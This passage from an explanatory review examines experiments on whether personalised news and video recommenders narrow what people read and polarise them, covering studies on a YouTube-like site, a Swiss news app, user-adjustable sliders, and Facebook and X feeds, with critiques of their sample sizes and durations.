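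The evidence that only moderates respond to like-minded news is weak, because the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant. The balanced feed also did little to balance what most people read. Left-wing Germans read an average of 2.84 articles favoured by people like themselves with the like-minded feed, 2.82 with the balanced feed and 1.22 with the random feed. Only right-wing participants read clearly fewer such articles with the balanced feed than with the like-minded one. If most people read a similar mix of articles with either feed, the feeds' different effects must come from the teasers, other differences between the articles, or chance.

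### Slanted recommendations on a video site

In a larger set of experiments, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 8,883 people across four studies on a video site built to resemble YouTube. This team is different from the one that simulated political news readers.

In the first three studies, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. A balanced set had two liberal and two conservative videos. A slanted set had three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

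The slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos people chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Their policy attitudes barely changed on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In one study on the minimum wage, conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The other comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations showed no clear effect on attitudes.

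These results are weaker evidence against filter bubbles than the sample size suggests. Each person chose only four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to a quarter to a half of one video per person. The recommendations also matched the slant of the latest choice, so a liberal who chose one conservative video then got conservative recommendations. Few people could have spent the session in anything close to a closed bubble.

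The fourth study showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with more conservative views than those who watched liberal ones. Since the videos could persuade people, the slanted recommendations probably had little effect partly because they changed so little of what people watched.

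### Five weeks of politically varied news

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) built a phone app with articles from Swiss news outlets across the political spectrum and hid each article's source. For five weeks, one group got articles that matched their politics, another got articles from across the spectrum, and a control group got the newest articles first.

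The software used each reader's answers to more than 20 policy questions to place them on two scales, left to right and conservative to liberal. It then gave each article the average position of the people who read it, with more weight for those who liked it. The average distance between readers and the articles they read was 0.21 in the like-minded group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.43 in the varied group. Even so, the three groups gave the app's news similar ratings for breadth and impartiality.

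After the five weeks, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they could relate to political opinions different from their own. People in the varied group scored higher than the control group, especially if they were conservative. The published coefficients imply a gain of 1.4 points for the most conservative readers, a gain of 0.2 for those in the middle, and a loss of 1.1 for the most liberal. If these figures are right, varied news made the most liberal readers less tolerant, although Heitz and colleagues describe the effect on liberals as a smaller benefit.

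These figures rest on very few people, though, with 28 in the varied group, 35 in the like-minded group and 88 in the control group. Heitz and colleagues had recruited 265 people but surveyed only those who used the app enough, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. They measured tolerance with one question, asked only at the end. The like-minded group also scored somewhat higher than the control group, which is hard to explain if tolerance comes from seeing varied opinions.

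The experiment offers limited evidence on whether readers become less informed about public affairs. Participants rated their own political knowledge, interest and influence, and reported how often they voted, signed petitions or discussed politics. The groups did not differ clearly on either set of questions. But people can misjudge how much they know, and the experiment varied the political slant of the news rather than the amount of political news. It therefore can't show whether someone whose feed fills with sport and celebrities ends up knowing less about government. A better test would vary the share of public-affairs news and then quiz people on it.

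### Fewer stories in common

Personalisation almost inevitably reduces the number of articles that readers share. If everyone gets the same five popular articles, any two readers have all five in common. If each reader gets five articles drawn separately at random from a pool of 250, two readers share 0.1 articles on average. Personalised lists fall in between. Personalisation at Aftenposten spread subscribers across many more articles a day, so any two subscribers probably had fewer articles in common.

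Readers who share fewer articles can still share as many topics, since two people can discuss a rail strike after reading different reports about it. At The Washington Post, AI-written search answers gave readers a wider range of topics and more information on the most popular ones. Recommenders can also be designed to give readers articles in common, as Heitz and colleagues did by adding extra articles from the political centre to the varied feed so that its readers would have some to discuss.

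The tests at Aftenposten and Ekstra Bladet didn't measure whether any discussion followed. They also didn't record which issues readers considered important, so they can't show whether personalisation weakened agreement about what matters.

### Giving readers the controls

If narrow recommendations leave some readers worse off, one remedy is to let them adjust the recommender. Liu and colleagues gave half of the 102 American voters in their experiment two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes. One slider showed the average political stance of the recommended articles on that topic, and the other showed the topic's share of the list. Moving either one immediately re-ranked the articles. The site opened the page with the sliders after every five rated articles and after three down-votes in a row, so people saw them even if they never looked for the settings.

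Liu and colleagues scored extremeness from 0, when every article was politically neutral, to 2, when every article was strongly liberal or conservative. They divided people into three groups by how extreme their first recommendations were.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | What happened without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | Fell by 0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | Little change |
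| High | −0.40 | Little change |

People whose lists were fairly extreme used the sliders to moderate them, while those with the mildest lists made them somewhat more extreme. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot". But each row covers only about 34 people, and the differences between readers with and without sliders aren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

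Overall political variety fell about as much with the sliders as without them. A list can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. For example, a list split evenly among five stances, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, has an extremeness of 1.2 and the highest possible variety. If the reader replaces every article with a neutral one, both scores drop to 0.

The groups with and without sliders both initially agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. When Liu and colleagues showed the group without sliders a chart of the stances in their articles, many fewer agreed. Readers may therefore need to see this information before they can decide whether to change their settings. The group with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommenders work, but they enjoyed the articles less.

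Large platforms now offer controls too. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes Facebook settings, announced in October 2026, that let people request changes in their own words. Facebook combines these requests with its existing data about the user, so a later click might bring back a topic the user rejected. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that a request to remove a topic should stay in force until the user changes it or the agreed period ends. He also warns that controls could work as promised without reducing polarisation, and that many people never open their settings.

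### Could short experiments miss slow effects?

Ludwig and colleagues think using a recommender every day could have larger effects than the single sitting in their study. Liu, Hu and colleagues accept that months or years of slanted recommendations might change people in ways that 23 minutes cannot, but they point out that much shorter exposure is often enough to change opinions. In the persuasion experiments they reviewed from a decade of one scientific journal, people typically saw the material for 101 seconds. They argue that if recommendations were radicalising people on the scale some critics describe, a study of nearly 9,000 people should have found a substantial shift.

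Which argument is stronger depends on how long small effects last. Suppose each day's recommendations shift someone's attitude by *e*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains the next day. After many days, the total shift approaches

$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

A daily shift of 0.01 would be too small for the video experiments to detect reliably. It would add up to 0.02 if half of the accumulated shift carried over each day, and to 0.10 if 90% did. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.02 is trivial but 0.10 is substantial. Neither Ludwig and colleagues nor the video researchers followed up with participants weeks later, so their results can't show which total is closer to the truth.

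The same arithmetic is a reason not to extrapolate from Ludwig and colleagues' result. If moderates became more polarised by a fifth of a standard deviation every day and none of that change faded, they would move by more than a standard deviation within a week. Such a rapid change would be hard to miss, so most of the effect probably fades, or it stops growing.

Longer trials on social media provide some direct evidence. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month trial with 23,377 American users around the 2020 election. The researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% for one group, compared with 54% in the control group. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers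 could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. But news made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw, so the change affected little news.

Reducing like-minded content also tests whether an effect can be reversed, not whether it happened in the first place. This difference mattered in a 2023 experiment that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

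The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they switched it off. On a news site, a click history built up from earlier recommendations could have a similar lasting effect. However, people who originally chose the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence. The change also reflects the political slant of X's algorithm rather than a loss of variety as such, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

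Hostility in a feed may matter more than one-sidedness. Gauthier and colleagues describe another experiment on X, in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed did change affective polarisation. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that changing the political mix often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. If so, a recommender could make readers more hostile without reducing the number of topics or viewpoints they see, and most diversity measures would not detect the change.

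The most direct test for harm that builds up slowly would be to give people a deliberately narrow feed for months, but this would be hard to justify. To minimise ethical concerns, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. A newspaper introducing personalisation for the first time could avoid much of this problem by giving it to a random half of its readers and surveying both halves before the launch and for a year afterwards.
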